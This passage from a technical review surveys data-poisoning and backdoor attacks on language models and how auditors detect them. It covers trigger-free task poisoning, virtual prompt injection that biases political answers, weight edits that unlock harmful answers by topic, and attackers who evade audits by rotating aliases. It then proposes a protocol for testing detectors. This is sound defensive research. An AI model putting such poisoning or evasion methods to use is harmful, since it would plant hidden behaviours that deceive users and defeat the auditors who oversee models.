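Sun and colleagues repeated the main experiment on 108 versions of Qwen2.5-7B, and the same audit reported the correct task for 61. Stage A ranked the poisoned task first for 71 of these models, compared with 12 of the Llama models. But the audit also named an incorrect task for 20 poisoned Qwen models, and 19 of these reports named the same dialogue-summarization task from the clean training data. An auditor would correctly conclude from these 20 reports that the models were poisoned, but the conclusion would rest on the wrong task. The summarization task also produced the false alarm on one of the nine clean Qwen models.

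The results also held when Sun and colleagues trained all the weights instead of using LoRA, although such attacks were harder to carry out. In the first set of 72 models, with 50 or 100 poisoned examples each, only 16 attacks succeeded, all at the higher of two learning rates. The audit identified the correct task for 15 of the 16 and flagged none of the 18 clean models trained the same way. In another set of 54 models with different planted content, it found all 22 successful attacks.

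They also tested attackers who tried to avoid detection by Stage B. In one experiment with 12 models, the attackers' changes reduced the ASR of every model, and the audit detected both models that still reached 60%. In an earlier experiment with only three models, two stayed above 60%, and the audit missed one of those. These results show a trade-off between hiding an attack and keeping it effective. However, the first group of attackers didn't know the audit's final rules, and an attacker who did might do better.

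### Topics and concepts as activation conditions

An attacker who doesn't use a trigger can choose conditions other than a task. In *Backdooring Instruction-Tuned Large Language Models with Virtual Prompt Injection*, Yan, Yadav and colleagues (2023) trained a model to behave as if users had added a hidden instruction to certain requests. For example, if a user asked for an analysis of Joe Biden's health care plan, the model would answer as if the user had also asked it to describe Biden negatively. The attacker uses this instruction to generate biased answers, then pairs them with the original requests, so the instruction doesn't appear in the training data.

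Poisoning 52 examples, or 0.1% of the training data, raised the share of negative answers about Biden from 0% to 40%. With 520 poisoned examples, the share reached 44.5%. The attack had the largest effect on answers about OpenAI, where the negative share rose from 6% to 72%, and the smallest on answers about abortion, where it rose from 10% to 32%. Another version of the attack made the model add a harmless line that prints "pwned!" to 39.6% of its Python programs, but only 3% of its Java programs.

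Sun and colleagues tested Stage A on the Python attack, using groups of prompts instead of their usual 141 tasks. The Python group ranked first of 47 for all four pairs of models in one test, and first of 14 for six of seven pairs in another. It never ranked first in comparisons of two clean models. However, the reference models were clean models fine-tuned on Alpaca, not base models. Alpaca is the instruction dataset that Yan and colleagues had poisoned, so harmless training had changed both models in a pair in much the same way. An auditor with only the original base model would face a harder problem, because ordinary instruction training changes how a model responds to nearly every request.

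Stage B would probably miss the Python attack even if Stage A found it, because the attack's rate of 39.6% is below the threshold. It is also below 0.489, the highest score among the tests on clean models, so a threshold low enough to catch the attack would also flag at least one of those tests. Yan and colleagues measured the 39.6% rate by asking the model to complete unfinished programs, whereas the poisoned examples asked it to write programs from scratch. They suggest that this mismatch weakened the attack, so prompts closer to the training data might give a higher score.

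The negative answers about Biden are a more basic problem because they share an attitude rather than a phrase. An auditor could have another model rate the sentiment of the fine-tuned and base models' answers, topic by topic. Yan and colleagues used a similar rating to measure their attack, and a rise from 0% to 44.5% would be easy to see. But the auditor has to decide to measure sentiment, and would need a different rating for false claims or unsafe code.

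A defender who has the training data can also filter it by quality. The attacker removes the hidden instruction, so the biased answers often fit the remaining requests poorly. Yan and colleagues had ChatGPT rate the quality of each example and discarded those with low ratings, which removed most of the poisoned examples in most versions of the attack. Filtering worked less well against attacks that biased answers about abortion or made the model more positive about Biden, since a favourable answer can still be a good one.

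*Concept-ROT* (Grimes et al., 2025) uses a concept as the activation condition. When a prompt involves a concept such as computer science or ancient civilizations, the model answers harmful questions that it would otherwise refuse. The attacker edits a small set of weights directly, so this isn't data poisoning in the strict sense, and a search of the training data would find nothing.

A comparison with the original model can still find the change. Sun and colleagues applied Stage A to eight edited models with 33 groups of prompts, and the attacker's concept ranked among the top three for seven of the models. This is good evidence that Stage A doesn't depend on how the attacker changed the model. Stage B has less evidence to use, since answers to different harmful questions needn't share any words. An auditor would do better to check whether the model refuses such questions less often when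 they involve one of the highest-ranked concepts.

### What the comparison assumes

The comparison depends on the base model being trustworthy. If an attacker poisoned it before fine-tuning, both models may mention Guatemala in their poems, and Stage B will discard the word. The comparison therefore cannot detect the kind of poison that Souly and colleagues added during initial training, at least if fine-tuning leaves the behaviour unchanged. The same problem can arise when a developer starts from someone else's fine-tuned model. The bias that Chaudhari and colleagues planted with altered chemistry problems survived further training on clean data, so a comparison with the immediate parent could miss it, and an auditor would have to use an earlier model instead.

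A model other than the base model can sometimes serve as the reference. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* includes two versions of Llama 2 in which a secret suffix unlocks harmful answers. The trusted model was the official instruction-tuned Llama 2, which shares a base with the two suspects but isn't an ancestor of either. The method couldn't recover the suffix, but requests for help with terrorism, explosives, cyberattacks and identity theft were among the five prompt groups where the models differed most. A trusted related model may therefore be enough to reveal tampering, although it also differs from the suspect for harmless reasons.

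Stage A needs token probabilities as well as text. The probabilities of the five most likely tokens at each position are enough if the auditor also keeps the total probability of all the others. With these, Stage A placed the poisoned task in the top three for 76 of the 108 Llama models, slightly more than the 73 with full distributions. But it needs the probabilities for a continuation that the auditor supplies, and some commercial interfaces don't provide them. Customers also can't query the base model if a company offers only its finished model.

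Requiring a recurring string excludes many of the attacks that carry over from one domain to another. Models trained on bad advice may suggest a robbery in one answer and an unsafe medicine in the next, with no phrase in common. The model that overstates the anonymity of a VPN can express the same false belief in many ways. A preference for cats does produce a recurring word, but the base model will probably use it too. If the base model used the word in only 3% of its answers, it would still have about a 94% chance of using it at least once in 90 answers, and Stage B would then exclude the word.

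The model that recommends NordVPN in 69% of its privacy advice is a better target. Its base model never made this recommendation in the original tests, so the name could well pass Stage B's rules and exceed the threshold. But the developer trained the model on long chains of reasoning, which probably changed its answers on many subjects. The auditor's list would have to include privacy advice, and the NordVPN recommendation would have to stand out from all the other changes.

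Image classifiers are largely outside the method's scope because developers often train them from scratch and they produce labels instead of text. In federated learning, the server has the model from the previous round, so it could compare it with the new model on a set of photographs. But it would need photographs of Southwest planes or something similar to catch the edge-case attack. The comparison also won't reveal a secret trigger phrase that none of the prompts contains, so a defender who wants to cover both kinds of attack still needs a trigger search.

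*CANARY*, a study of contaminated fine-tuning data, raises a more general objection to relying on what models write. It reports that harmful behaviour doesn't appear in generated text until more than 7.5% of the data is contaminated. Its proposed detector instead uses the difference between hidden states from two passes over the same unlabelled prompts, presumably one through each model. A sparse autoencoder filters out changes in style, and the detector reaches an AUC of 1.000 with 1% contamination.

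Task-level poisoning is a clear exception to that claim about generated text. Ten poisoned examples among 1,010, also about 1% of the data, were enough to make some models mention the planted content in most of their poems. The prompts may explain the difference, because an auditor who never asks for a poem will see nothing unusual, however much of the data is poisoned. CANARY's results are still a reason to keep looking at internal states. Sun and colleagues located the poisoned task less often with raw differences in hidden states than with output probabilities, but they didn't filter out changes in style first.

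## Whether detection is possible without assumptions about the attack

Every detector described so far relies on an assumption that an attacker can break, such as the presence of a trigger. Three groups of researchers have argued that a universal detector, one that works whatever the attacker does, is impossible or impractical. Some of their arguments apply better than others to poison without a trigger.

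### Searching every possible input

Wang and colleagues, who introduced edge-case backdoors, give two reasons why a backdoor may be hard to find in a finished network, the first of which is computational. Suppose the defender has the network f and a reference function g that gives the right answer for every input, so that a backdoor is any input on which f and g differ. Wang and colleagues use *3-SAT*, a logic puzzle in which the solver must set variables to true or false so that every clause in a list holds. They convert any such puzzle into a network f that outputs zero everywhere unless the puzzle has a solution, and they let g be zero everywhere. A method that could always detect a difference quickly could therefore also tell quickly whether any 3-SAT puzzle has a solution, which most computer scientists believe is impossible.

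This proof covers trigger-free attacks, because it counts a wrong answer on any input as a backdoor. But it requires the defender to rule out even a single wrong answer, and most defenders have an easier problem. If a model misbehaves on 1% of the requests an auditor samples from, a random sample of 300 has a 95% chance of revealing the misbehavior.

The second reason applies to gradient-based methods such as Neural Cleanse. Wang and colleagues construct two networks that both output zero, with zero gradient, everywhere except in a tiny region of the input space. A search that starts outside this region has no gradient to follow toward it, and a random starting point almost never falls inside it.

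The printed proof contains a slip. The inputs are n random numbers between 0 and 1, and the supposedly tiny region contains every input whose average is at least ½, which is half of them. Raising the threshold to ¾ repairs the proof. Hoeffding's inequality, which limits how far an average is likely to stray from its expected value, then gives the region a probability of at most

exp(−2n(¼)²) = exp(−n/8)

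For the 3,072 numbers in a CIFAR-10 image, this is about 10^-167.

The region has no trigger, so this proof also covers trigger-free attacks. However, the region is easy to guess. If the numbers are pixel values, it consists of very bright images, so a defender could find it by trying an all-white image. Similarly, random strings of tokens would practically never form a request for a poem, but a person testing a language model might well ask for one in the first few minutes. The proof is therefore weak evidence that a defender who searches among meaningful inputs would fail.

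Wang and colleagues' main theorem concerns whether a backdoor can exist, not whether anyone can detect it. Suppose an attacker wants a network to give chosen wrong answers on m rare inputs, and that changing each input by at most ε would already produce the wrong answer. Such slightly altered inputs are called *adversarial examples*, and ordinary image classifiers usually have them. The attacker can then change the weights W of a single layer so that the network gives the wrong answers on the unaltered inputs and its usual answers on the clean data. The change needs to be no larger than

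‖W − W′‖ ≤ ε√m / ρ

where ρ is the smallest singular value of the matrix of activations entering that layer. It follows that a network with no room for a small backdoor of this kind can't have adversarial examples either. Since preventing adversarial examples is a major unsolved problem, so is preventing backdoors.

The theorem covers edge cases because the m inputs need not share a trigger or any other feature. But it doesn't cover data poisoning, because it assumes the attacker writes the new weights directly. A malicious client in federated learning can do this, but the proof doesn't show that training on poisoned samples would produce the same weights.

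The proof also requires ρ to be above zero, which is possible only if the layer has at least as many inputs as there are clean and rare samples combined. The fully connected layers in Wang and colleagues' CIFAR-10 network have 512 inputs, but CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images, so for those layers the theorem can't guarantee that the network's outputs on the whole dataset stay the same.

### Triggers and natural features

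Unlimited computing power would not remove every obstacle. In *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks*, Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues (2023) argue that a defender can't distinguish a trigger from a natural feature without assuming something about the data or the attack. They support this with examples, not a theorem. In one, they pasted hats onto some of the cats in ImageNet and left the labels unchanged. The trained classifier was then more likely to predict "cat" when they added a hat to a picture of something else. Cats in hats are unusual, but a real dataset might include a few, correctly labelled as cats.

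An attacker may not need to alter the training data. Adding a tennis ball to a photograph can make an ordinary ImageNet classifier label it "tennis ball", and adding antlers to an image makes CIFAR-10 classifiers more likely to label it "deer".

Khaddaj and colleagues define a backdoor attack by a function that adds a trigger to inputs, so their argument formally covers only triggers. But they define a feature as any yes-or-no property of an input, and "asks for a poem" is such a property, so the argument extends naturally to the poem attack. Suppose Guatemala's tourist board fine-tunes a model on the same 1,010 examples because it wants poems that mention the country. Its data and model could be identical to the victim's. Any detector that examines only the data, the model and the base model would give the same result in both cases, so it would be wrong in one of them.

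To tell poisoned behavior from intended behavior, the defender needs to know what the owner wanted. A modest assumption is often enough. For example, few developers of a general assistant want most of its poems to mention Guatemala, and nobody who wants an accurate classifier would label a Southwest plane "truck".

Khaddaj and colleagues propose a different assumption, that the backdoor is the strongest feature in the data. Let g(k) be a model's average performance on examples with a certain feature when its training set contains k other examples with that feature. The feature's strength is the improvement from adding one more:

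s(k) = g(k + 1) − g(k)

An effective backdoor must be strong at some number k of poisoned examples, because the behaviour is absent with none of them and reliable with all of them. To estimate strength, researchers trained 100,000 small networks for each of eight attacks on CIFAR-10, mostly on random halves of the data. They then searched for groups of examples that strengthened each other's effect. Their scores separated poisoned images from clean ones with AUCs of 0.74 to 0.96. After they removed the highest-scoring images and retrained, accuracy on images with the trigger was 83–85% in every case, where before it had been as low as 11%.

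The assumption initially failed for one attack that poisoned 5% of the data. Half of the poisoned images were enough to teach the model the backdoor, so adding another made no difference and the backdoor's measured strength was close to zero. Training on random 30% subsets of the data solved the problem.

All eight attacks used triggers, and the assumption is less convincing for a poisoned task. Khaddaj and colleagues give a rare dog breed as an example of a strong feature, because each added photograph quickly improves accuracy on that breed. A harmless task with ten examples could be as strong a feature as the ten poems.

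### Detection as a statistical test

*On the (In)feasibility of ML Backdoor Detection as an Hypothesis Testing Problem* (Pichler, Romanelli and colleagues, 2024) gives a formal limit on how well a detector can identify poisoning from training data. In the paper's model, clean samples come from a distribution P₀ and poisoned samples from another distribution P_b. Each of the N samples in a poisoned dataset comes from P_b with probability γ and from P₀ otherwise. The detector must decide whether a dataset is clean or poisoned. Its error rate α is the average of its error rates on the two kinds of dataset, so random guessing gives α = ½.

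The main theorem assumes a defender who has the training data and knows P₀ exactly, but doesn't know P_b. Most defenders know far less. A defender with only a trained model and some clean samples can do no better, and a clean base model wouldn't help, because anyone with the training data could already repeat the fine-tuning.

The result depends on how much the two distributions may overlap. Pichler and colleagues allow any pair whose *total variation distance* is at least 1 − β. This distance is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions give to the same event, and it equals 1 when they have no samples in common. If β is above zero and there are infinitely many possible samples, every detector faces some combination of clean data and poison on which it does essentially no better than guessing. If the number of possible samples is a large finite number K,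 a detector with error rate α needs a dataset of at least about

N ≈ √(βK ln(1/2α))

samples. With β = 0.001 and α = 10%, that comes to 10^3697 images for CIFAR-10. Even for a small table of heart disease records, it comes to about 100,000.

In the proof, clean data is drawn uniformly from all K possible samples. The attacker secretly picks M of these at random and draws all the poison from them. Each could also appear in clean data, so the poison can be detected only if a sample repeats. Repeats are unlikely when N² is much smaller than M.

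This step requires the poison to lie inside the clean distribution, which is not true of the poem attack as *PoisonForge* formally describes it. There, the two distributions don't overlap, so β = 0 and the lower limit on N disappears. A defender who knows P₀ can simply check whether any training sample is impossible under it. This check never flags a clean dataset, and misses a poisoned one only if no poison happened to be drawn, so

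α = (1 − γ)^N / 2

With 1,010 samples and a γ of 1%, the error rate is about 0.002%. Pichler and colleagues say that detection is always possible without overlap, which is right if the dataset is large enough that it probably contains some poison.

The check would also work for edge-case poison, because a sample in this model includes its label. A Southwest plane labelled "truck" can be impossible under P₀ even though the photograph alone is possible. It is less clear whether the check would work for the chemistry problems, where only the reasoning is altered.

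Out-of-domain poison therefore falls outside the impossibility proof only when the defender knows exactly where the clean domain ends. Developers usually have a limited number of clean samples, which may not be enough to tell whether a request for a poem is outside the domain or just rare within it. Pichler and colleagues prove that enough clean samples can make up for not knowing the two distributions if, and only if, out-of-distribution detection is *learnable* for the datasets the defender might face. Learnable means that, with enough clean samples, the defender can always find a test close to the best possible one. Detection isn't learnable if the clean data could be anything, so the defender again has to assume something about the data.

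Another weakness of the theorem as an account of real attacks is that the definition doesn't require the poison to work. In the hard case, the attacker's list is random, so a model trained on some items from the list learns nothing about the others. The poison affects the model no more than clean samples would.

Pichler and colleagues also give an example of a working attack, on a classifier that divides points in a plane into two classes. The detector projects the labelled points onto one line and tests whether their distribution along it looks typical of clean data. An attacker who knows the line moves about half of the 150 points and flips their labels in a way that preserves this distribution. The classifier's decision boundary moves, but the test gives a p-value of 0.24 and doesn't detect the change. Almost any test would detect it in the perpendicular direction, where the clean and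 poisoned averages are about seven standard deviations apart. The example shows how an attacker can evade a detector they know, but not that a working attack can evade every detector.

### What the poison has to teach

Poison works only if a model can learn from it, which limits how well the attacker can hide the activation condition. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) proves this. Let V(x) be 1 if input x should activate the behaviour and 0 otherwise. The attacker trains a model on m inputs whose answers depend on V. If the model then misbehaves when V(x) = 1 and behaves normally when V(x) = 0, it has learned V from m examples. Anyone can then use the model as a classifier for V by giving it an input and checking whether the attacker's answer appears.

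A defender with m labelled examples of their own could therefore repeat the training and recover the condition about as accurately as the attacker taught it. If no efficient method can learn a condition, an attacker can't teach it through poisoned labels. This rules out conditions where someone needs the attacker's cryptographic secret to recognise the inputs that meet them.

Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. For the first two conditions in the table, each input was a sequence of 16 numbers from 0 to 1,023. The attacker trained on 10,000 activating inputs along with other inputs. The defender trained the same base model on the same number of labelled examples to classify whether an input met the condition, a task on which guessing gives 50% accuracy.

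| Condition | Attacker's accuracy (%) | Defender's accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| The number in one secret position is at least 512 | 86–94 | 85–93 |
| A sum with 16 secret weights leaves a remainder of at least 512 when divided by 1,024 | 50–51 | 48–51 |
| A certain sentence structure | 86 | 84 |
| A certain writing style | 79 | 80 |
| A statistical pattern of words | 90 | 88 |

With the secret weights, the models memorised much of their training data but learned no rule that worked on new sequences. Sixteen numbers are too few for real cryptographic security, so this result is about what ordinary fine-tuning can learn.

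V can be any yes-or-no property, so the proof covers "asks for a poem" and "shows a Southwest plane" as well as triggers. The proof requires the training inputs to come from the same distribution as the inputs on which the behaviour later appears. The poem attack and the data-only edge-case attack meet this condition. The chemistry attack does not, because its altered samples are about chemistry and the behaviour appears in privacy advice. For the same reason, the proof does not cover preferences that models pick up from number sequences.

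The proof also doesn't cover attackers who write weights directly or tamper with the randomness used in training. According to Kaneko, the known cryptographic backdoors use these methods or others that don't involve poisoned labels. Someone who downloads a finished model from a stranger can't rely on the proof, since they don't know how the stranger made it.

The argument has a more basic limit as a reply to the sceptics, because it concerns reconstructing a condition from labelled examples, and a defender who has such examples has already seen the behaviour. Kaneko also tried to obtain examples from the model itself, using an existing trigger search on backdoors that required k different strings to appear together. With one or two strings, the defender needed no more examples than with perfect labels. With ten, most runs failed even with 10,000 examples. The search also relied on the attacker's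 fixed reply, which a defender usually doesn't know in advance.

An attacker with few samples is still limited to conditions the model can learn from them. With only ten activating sequences, Kaneko's models did no better than guessing even on the rule about a single position, and with 100 they reached only 53–62%. Ten examples are enough for the poem attack, presumably because the base model can already recognise a request for a poem. The two experiments are very different, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that an attacker with few poisoned samples and no trigger has to choose a condition the model already understands, such as a familiar task or topic. Defenders can list many of these conditions, whereas a secret phrase is hard to guess but easy for a model to learn. In this respect, trigger-free attacks may be easier to find.

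### The assumption behind each approach

The impossibility results concern the worst case, so a detector can still catch most of the attacks it meets. Pichler and colleagues state that detection can work in specific scenarios. For example, the audit in *Localize-and-Detect* found most of the successful attacks in its main experiments.

The worst case still matters because attackers can study a published detector and choose an attack that breaks its assumption. Pichler and colleagues therefore recommend designing detectors on the assumption that the attacker knows the defence and can adapt to it. Khaddaj and colleagues classify several families of defence by their assumptions and by how an attacker could evade them. The table draws on their classification and adds approaches that inspect a finished model or compare it with another.

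| Approach | Assumption | Attack that would break it |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger reconstruction | A small pattern activates the behaviour on most inputs | Poems that mention Guatemala |
| Spectral signatures and activation clustering | Poisoned and clean samples separate in the network's features | Poison designed to have features like those of clean samples |
| Filtering against clean samples | The clean samples cover every legitimate domain, and the poison lies outside them | Altered reasoning in genuine chemistry problems |
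| Removing samples that don't improve accuracy on clean data | Poisoned samples don't help the model with clean ones | Correctly labelled images that contain a trigger |
| Removing the strongest feature | No natural feature with equally many examples affects the model more | A weak attack on a dataset that also has a small, distinctive, harmless task |
| Looking for an unusual class in a classifier | The attacker's class wins by an unusual margin or covers an unusually large region | A few Southwest planes labelled "truck" |
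| Matching a trusted model's activations to the suspect's | The behaviour rarely appears on the prompts used for matching | A poisoned poem task, if those prompts include requests for poems |
| Comparing answers with the base model's | The base model is clean, the auditor tests the poisoned task, and the planted content recurs in the same words | Negative answers about Joe Biden that share no phrase |

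## How detectors are tested, and whether they can tell poisoning from harmless training

Even when a detector's assumption holds, the detector may be responding to something other than poison. Harmless fine-tuning also changes a model, and any varied dataset contains unusual samples. A filter may flag the ten poems about Guatemala because of their subject, or only because the dataset contains no other poems. A researcher can check by replacing them with ten ordinary poems written for the same titles and running the filter again. If the filter flags those too, it is detecting new tasks rather than poison. The same comparison works for detectors that inspect finished models, but few published tests seem to include it.

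### What published tests measure

*SoK* (Abad, Krček and colleagues, 2025) reviews how researchers test backdoor defences, covering 183 papers published between 2018 and 2025. Some of these defences detect poison, while others prevent or remove it.

| What the papers used or reported | Share of papers |
|---|---|
| MNIST or CIFAR-10, two sets of small images | Over 73% |
| ImageNet-1K, a much larger and harder set | About 20% |
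| An attacker who adapts to the defence | About 58% |
| Attack success rate (ASR) | About 65% at AI conferences, 80% at security conferences |
| Accuracy on ordinary inputs | About 48% at AI conferences, 39% at security conferences |
| Running time | About 5% |
| A measure of how well the attack was hidden | 9 of 183 papers |

Most of the attacks in these tests are old. The two most common, BadNets and Blended, date from 2017, and the newest of the five most common dates from 2021. 58% of papers consider an adaptive attacker, although the paper's introduction describes such tests as almost nonexistent. That figure doesn't show how capable the attackers were.

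Abad and colleagues define a backdoor as behaviour that a trigger activates, so their survey doesn't cover attacks like the one on the poems. All five attacks in their own experiments also use triggers. They don't count the tests that include attacks without triggers, so the share of such tests is unknown, but it is probably very small.

A detector that flags every model would get a perfect score if it were tested only on poisoned models, so such a test can't reveal that a detector is responding to novelty rather than poisoning. Pichler and colleagues say that almost all defences have this weakness, because researchers don't report false positive rates on clean models. They give no count, but a review by Abad and colleagues supports them. Most of the papers in that review don't discuss what the defence does when there is no attack, although more recent papers do so more often.

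This omission can hide serious problems. Abad and colleagues ran more than a dozen defences on CIFAR-100 with default settings. Without poisoning, undefended models averaged about 80% accuracy, but spectral signatures lowered the average to 69%, and a defence called AIBD lowered it to 3.6%. With 0.5% of the data poisoned, AIBD reduced the ASR to zero, which would look like a complete success to anyone who didn't also check the accuracy. Better settings might have helped, but a defender who doesn't know whether there is an attack has little basis for choosing them.

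### Laboratory backdoors and realistic ones

Hughes, Xing and colleagues argue in a post on the online forum LessWrong that many laboratory backdoors would never reach users. In their view, a backdoor is worth defending against only if the model would pass an ordinary audit, with its abilities and normal behaviour intact. Many of the models they built for *ToxScreen* probably wouldn't pass. They were much easier to jailbreak than clean models, and their scores on TruthfulQA, a test of truthfulness, ranged from 7.5 points below those of clean fine-tuned models to 10 points above. Poison also made up 10% of the training data for most of them.

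If poisoning broadly damages the models used in a test, a detector can score well by responding to that damage, and may then miss a backdoor planted more carefully. This criticism applies less to the poem attack, which needed a poisoning rate of only 1% and changed scores on standard benchmarks by about one point on average. However, the training data for those models included only 1,000 clean examples, far fewer than many developers use.

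Hughes and colleagues still consider crude backdoors useful for testing, because a defence that fails on them will probably fail on more sophisticated ones. This is reasonable, but a more heavy-handed attack isn't always easier to detect. Yan, Mo and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Backdoor Detection Evaluation for Language Models*, demonstrated this with three detectors. On 140 sentiment classifiers from the TrojAI competition, the detectors identified 69–81% of the poisoned models and 83–100% of the clean ones. Yan and colleagues then poisoned their own text classifiers at three intensities:

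- Moderate training used typical settings.
- Conservative training used less poison and a lower learning rate.
- Aggressive training used a higher learning rate and continued for 200 passes through the data.

Both unusual intensities made backdoors harder to detect in 12 of 18 combinations of dataset, trigger and detector. One detector was a meta-classifier that had learned from summary statistics of each layer's weights in clean and poisoned models trained with typical settings. On a hate-speech dataset, changing the intensity reduced its detection rate from 100% to 0%.

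Aggressive training had moved the weights much further from those of a clean model, outside the range of the meta-classifier's training examples, so it missed the models that had changed most. It had apparently learned to recognise the usual way of making a benchmark model rather than the effect of poison. The experiments covered only one small language model and only attacks with triggers, but the failure doesn't seem specific to triggers. A detector tuned on poem attacks made with one learning rate could fail in the same way.

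The LessWrong post also claims more broadly that a defender can't find a well-made backdoor without knowing what the attacker wants. Ordinary models contain many behaviours that resemble backdoors. For example, a prompt that begins with "Respond Spanish:" gets an answer in Spanish. A search for every behaviour that depends on some condition would therefore produce many false positives.

A user who writes "Respond Spanish:" wants a reply in Spanish, but a user who asks for a poem about the sea hasn't asked for it to mention Guatemala. A detector can therefore look for content that the prompt doesn't call for. The audit in *Localize-and-Detect* does this in a simple way, and it found most of the successful attacks without knowing the planted content. The claim that detectors can't tell poisoning from harmless training is more convincing when the trigger is a secret phrase, because no auditor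 is likely to try it.

### Controls for attacks without a trigger

A *matched clean model* has learned the same task as the poisoned model, but from unpoisoned answers. Sun and colleagues made such models by fine-tuning on examples of the target task with their original responses. In the poem case, the matched model has learned to write poems but not to mention Guatemala. If a detector flags both models, it is responding to the new task rather than the poisoning.

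A control model that suits an attack with a trigger may not suit an attack without one. In *ToxScreen*, Hughes and colleagues trained a clean control for every configuration by leaving out the poisoned examples. This works well for a trigger such as "pls", because the remaining data includes the same instructions without the trigger. It works less well for the attack that makes a model write negatively about Elon Musk, because the remaining examples aren't about him. A detector could then tell the two models apart just because only one was trained on questions about Musk. A better control would also be trained on those questions, but with neutral answers.

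The same principle gives a control for each of the other attacks:

| Attack | Poisoned training samples | Matched clean samples |
|---|---|---|
| Edge-case backdoor | Southwest planes labelled "truck" | The same photographs labelled "aeroplane" |
| Model hijacking | A frog disguising a 2, labelled "bird" | The same image labelled "frog" |
| Task-level poisoning | Poems that mention Guatemala | Ordinary poems on the same titles |
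| Altered reasoning | Chemistry problems whose reasoning promotes NordVPN | The same problems with their original reasoning |
| Subliminal learning | Number sequences from a model told to love owls | Sequences from the same model without that instruction |

The poem row follows Sun and colleagues' method, and the plane row resembles the federated experiment in which honest clients held correctly labelled photographs. The hijacking and chemistry rows extend the idea to attacks whose researchers don't appear to have tested a detector this way.

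Matched models test a detector only on the tasks that the attackers chose. Sun and colleagues' 48 clean models, each trained on a different task, cover far more tasks. Testing on them revealed the false alarms over the word "record", which a test with only poems, dialogues and stories would have missed.

Even 48 ordinary tasks may be too easy a test. Suppose a bakery fine-tunes a customer service model to name the bakery in every answer. The base model would never use that name, so the audit would probably flag the fine-tuned model if customer service were among its shortlisted tasks. The pattern is the same as in the poem attack, except that the owner wants it. Many businesses might do something similar, so a realistic set of clean models should include some deliberately trained to repeat a harmless phrase.

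A detector's overall score also depends on the proportion of tested attacks that were successful. Sun and colleagues' audit identified the correct task for 52% of the poisoned models, with a rate of 85% for successful attacks and 20% for weaker ones. Changing the proportion of successful attacks could therefore move the overall rate almost anywhere between 20% and 85%, so separate results for each range of attack success rate are much more informative.

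AUC can also make a detector look better than it would be in use, because it summarises performance across all possible thresholds and a defender has to choose one. When Sun and colleagues gave the poisoned task to the second stage of the audit, that stage had an AUC of 0.982 but detected only 59% of the poisoned models at the chosen threshold.

Results also depend on chance, both in training and in sampling answers. The audit identified the correct task for 56, 55 and 53 of the 108 Llama models with three different sampling seeds, so its overall rate is fairly stable. Abad and colleagues found much more variation when they repeated one image experiment ten times. The attack success rate that remained after the defence varied considerably between runs for more than half of the defences, so a single run could have made a poor defence look good.

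Repeating a test on one model also can't show whether the method works on others. Across 12 of the poisoning settings, Sun and colleagues' audit found the correct task in eight for each of three sizes of Qwen and for Llama-3.1-8B, but in only four for the smaller Llama-3.2-3B. On that model, the second stage could detect ten of the 12 attacks when given the correct task, but the first stage usually left the task off the shortlist.

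Detectors that search a list also need a test in which the list omits the target, like the one Sun and colleagues ran. Without it, a researcher can't tell what a "clean" result means when the attacker has chosen a task that isn't on the list.

The final control tests the detector against an attacker who knows how it works. In one of Sun and colleagues' attacks, the attacker rotated the planted content through five aliases so that no single string recurred often enough to be flagged. The attack still succeeded in more than 60% of answers, and the audit missed it. Any attacker who has read the method could make this simple change, but a detector that groups words by meaning might catch it.

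### What a flag is worth

Suppose a public repository holds 10,000 fine-tuned models, ten of them poisoned (an assumed figure, since nobody knows the true number). An auditor checks every model with a detector that catches 52% of poisoned models and flags 3.3% of clean ones, the rates Sun and colleagues measured.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poisoned | 5 | 5 | 10 |
| Clean | 330 | 9,660 | 9,990 |

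Only about one flag in 64 is correct. Even a detector that caught all ten poisoned models would still raise 330 false alarms. For half of the flags to be correct, the detector would have to flag no more than about 0.05% of clean models.

The number of false alarms is also very uncertain, because the 3.3% rate comes from one false alarm among 30 clean models. A 95% confidence interval for the true rate runs from about 0.1% to 17%, or between about eight and 1,700 false alarms per 10,000 clean models. To show with 95% confidence that the rate is below 0.05%, a researcher would need to test about 6,000 clean models with no false alarms.

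The detector can still help decide which models to inspect first, because a flag raises the probability that a model is poisoned from 0.1% to about 1.6%. A pass is less informative, since it only halves the probability, to about 0.05%. The detector is much more useful where there is already reason for suspicion. If one in five models from a supplier were poisoned, about 80% of the flags on that supplier's models would be correct.

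A flag should therefore lead to a closer look rather than an accusation or automatic removal. A reviewer using Sun and colleagues' audit can begin by reading the strings it returns. At one minute per model, checking the 335 flagged models would take less than six hours. Most false alarms will probably involve strings like "make sure" and be easy to dismiss. But the audit detects some real attacks through words that look just as innocent, such as "shiny", so a hurried reviewer would also dismiss some poisoned models.

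For the remaining models, a different test is more useful than repeating the audit. The auditor could ask both the suspect model and the base model for many poems, varying the wording of the requests, and count how often Guatemala appears in each model's answers. A clear difference would confirm the behaviour but not show what caused it.

The next step is to ask the developer whether they intended the behaviour, which the bakery could easily answer. If the developer is surprised, they can search the training data for "Guatemala", remove the examples that contain it and retrain. Replacing those examples with ordinary poems would be better, because it would produce a matched clean model. If the new model stops mentioning Guatemala, the examples caused the behaviour. They may still have been included by accident, for instance as poems copied from a travel website, and only evidence about where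 the data came from can show whether anyone planted them.

A company deciding whether to use a model can reject it for unwanted behaviour without knowing whether an attacker was responsible. A repository needs much stronger evidence before it publicly labels a model as poisoned, because a false alarm could harm an honest developer.

### A minimum test protocol

The following protocol is for testing detectors that are said to find poisoning that uses no trigger. No source proposes the whole protocol, so the right-hand column shows which parts the sources recommend or use and which are inferred.

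| Requirement | Basis |
|---|---|
| Test attacks with and without triggers, at several training intensities | Varied attacks: Abad and colleagues. Intensities: Yan and colleagues. Attacks without triggers: inferred |
| Pair each poisoned model with a clean model that learned the same task | Matched tasks: Sun and colleagues. A control for every configuration: Hughes and colleagues |
| Add at least 300 clean models with varied specialities, some of which repeat a harmless phrase on purpose | Varied specialities: Sun and colleagues. The number and the repeated phrases: inferred |
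| Fix all rules and thresholds before the final test, and use new models for it | Inferred |
| Report successful and weaker attacks separately | Sun and colleagues |
| Repeat training and sampling with several seeds, on more than one model family | Abad and colleagues; Sun and colleagues |
| Reword the test prompts, and omit the target from any list of candidates | Sun and colleagues |
| Include an attacker who knows the final version of the detector | Adaptive attackers: Abad and colleagues; Pichler and colleagues. The final version: inferred |
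| Report false positives on clean models, and running time | False positives: Pichler and colleagues. Running time: Abad and colleagues |
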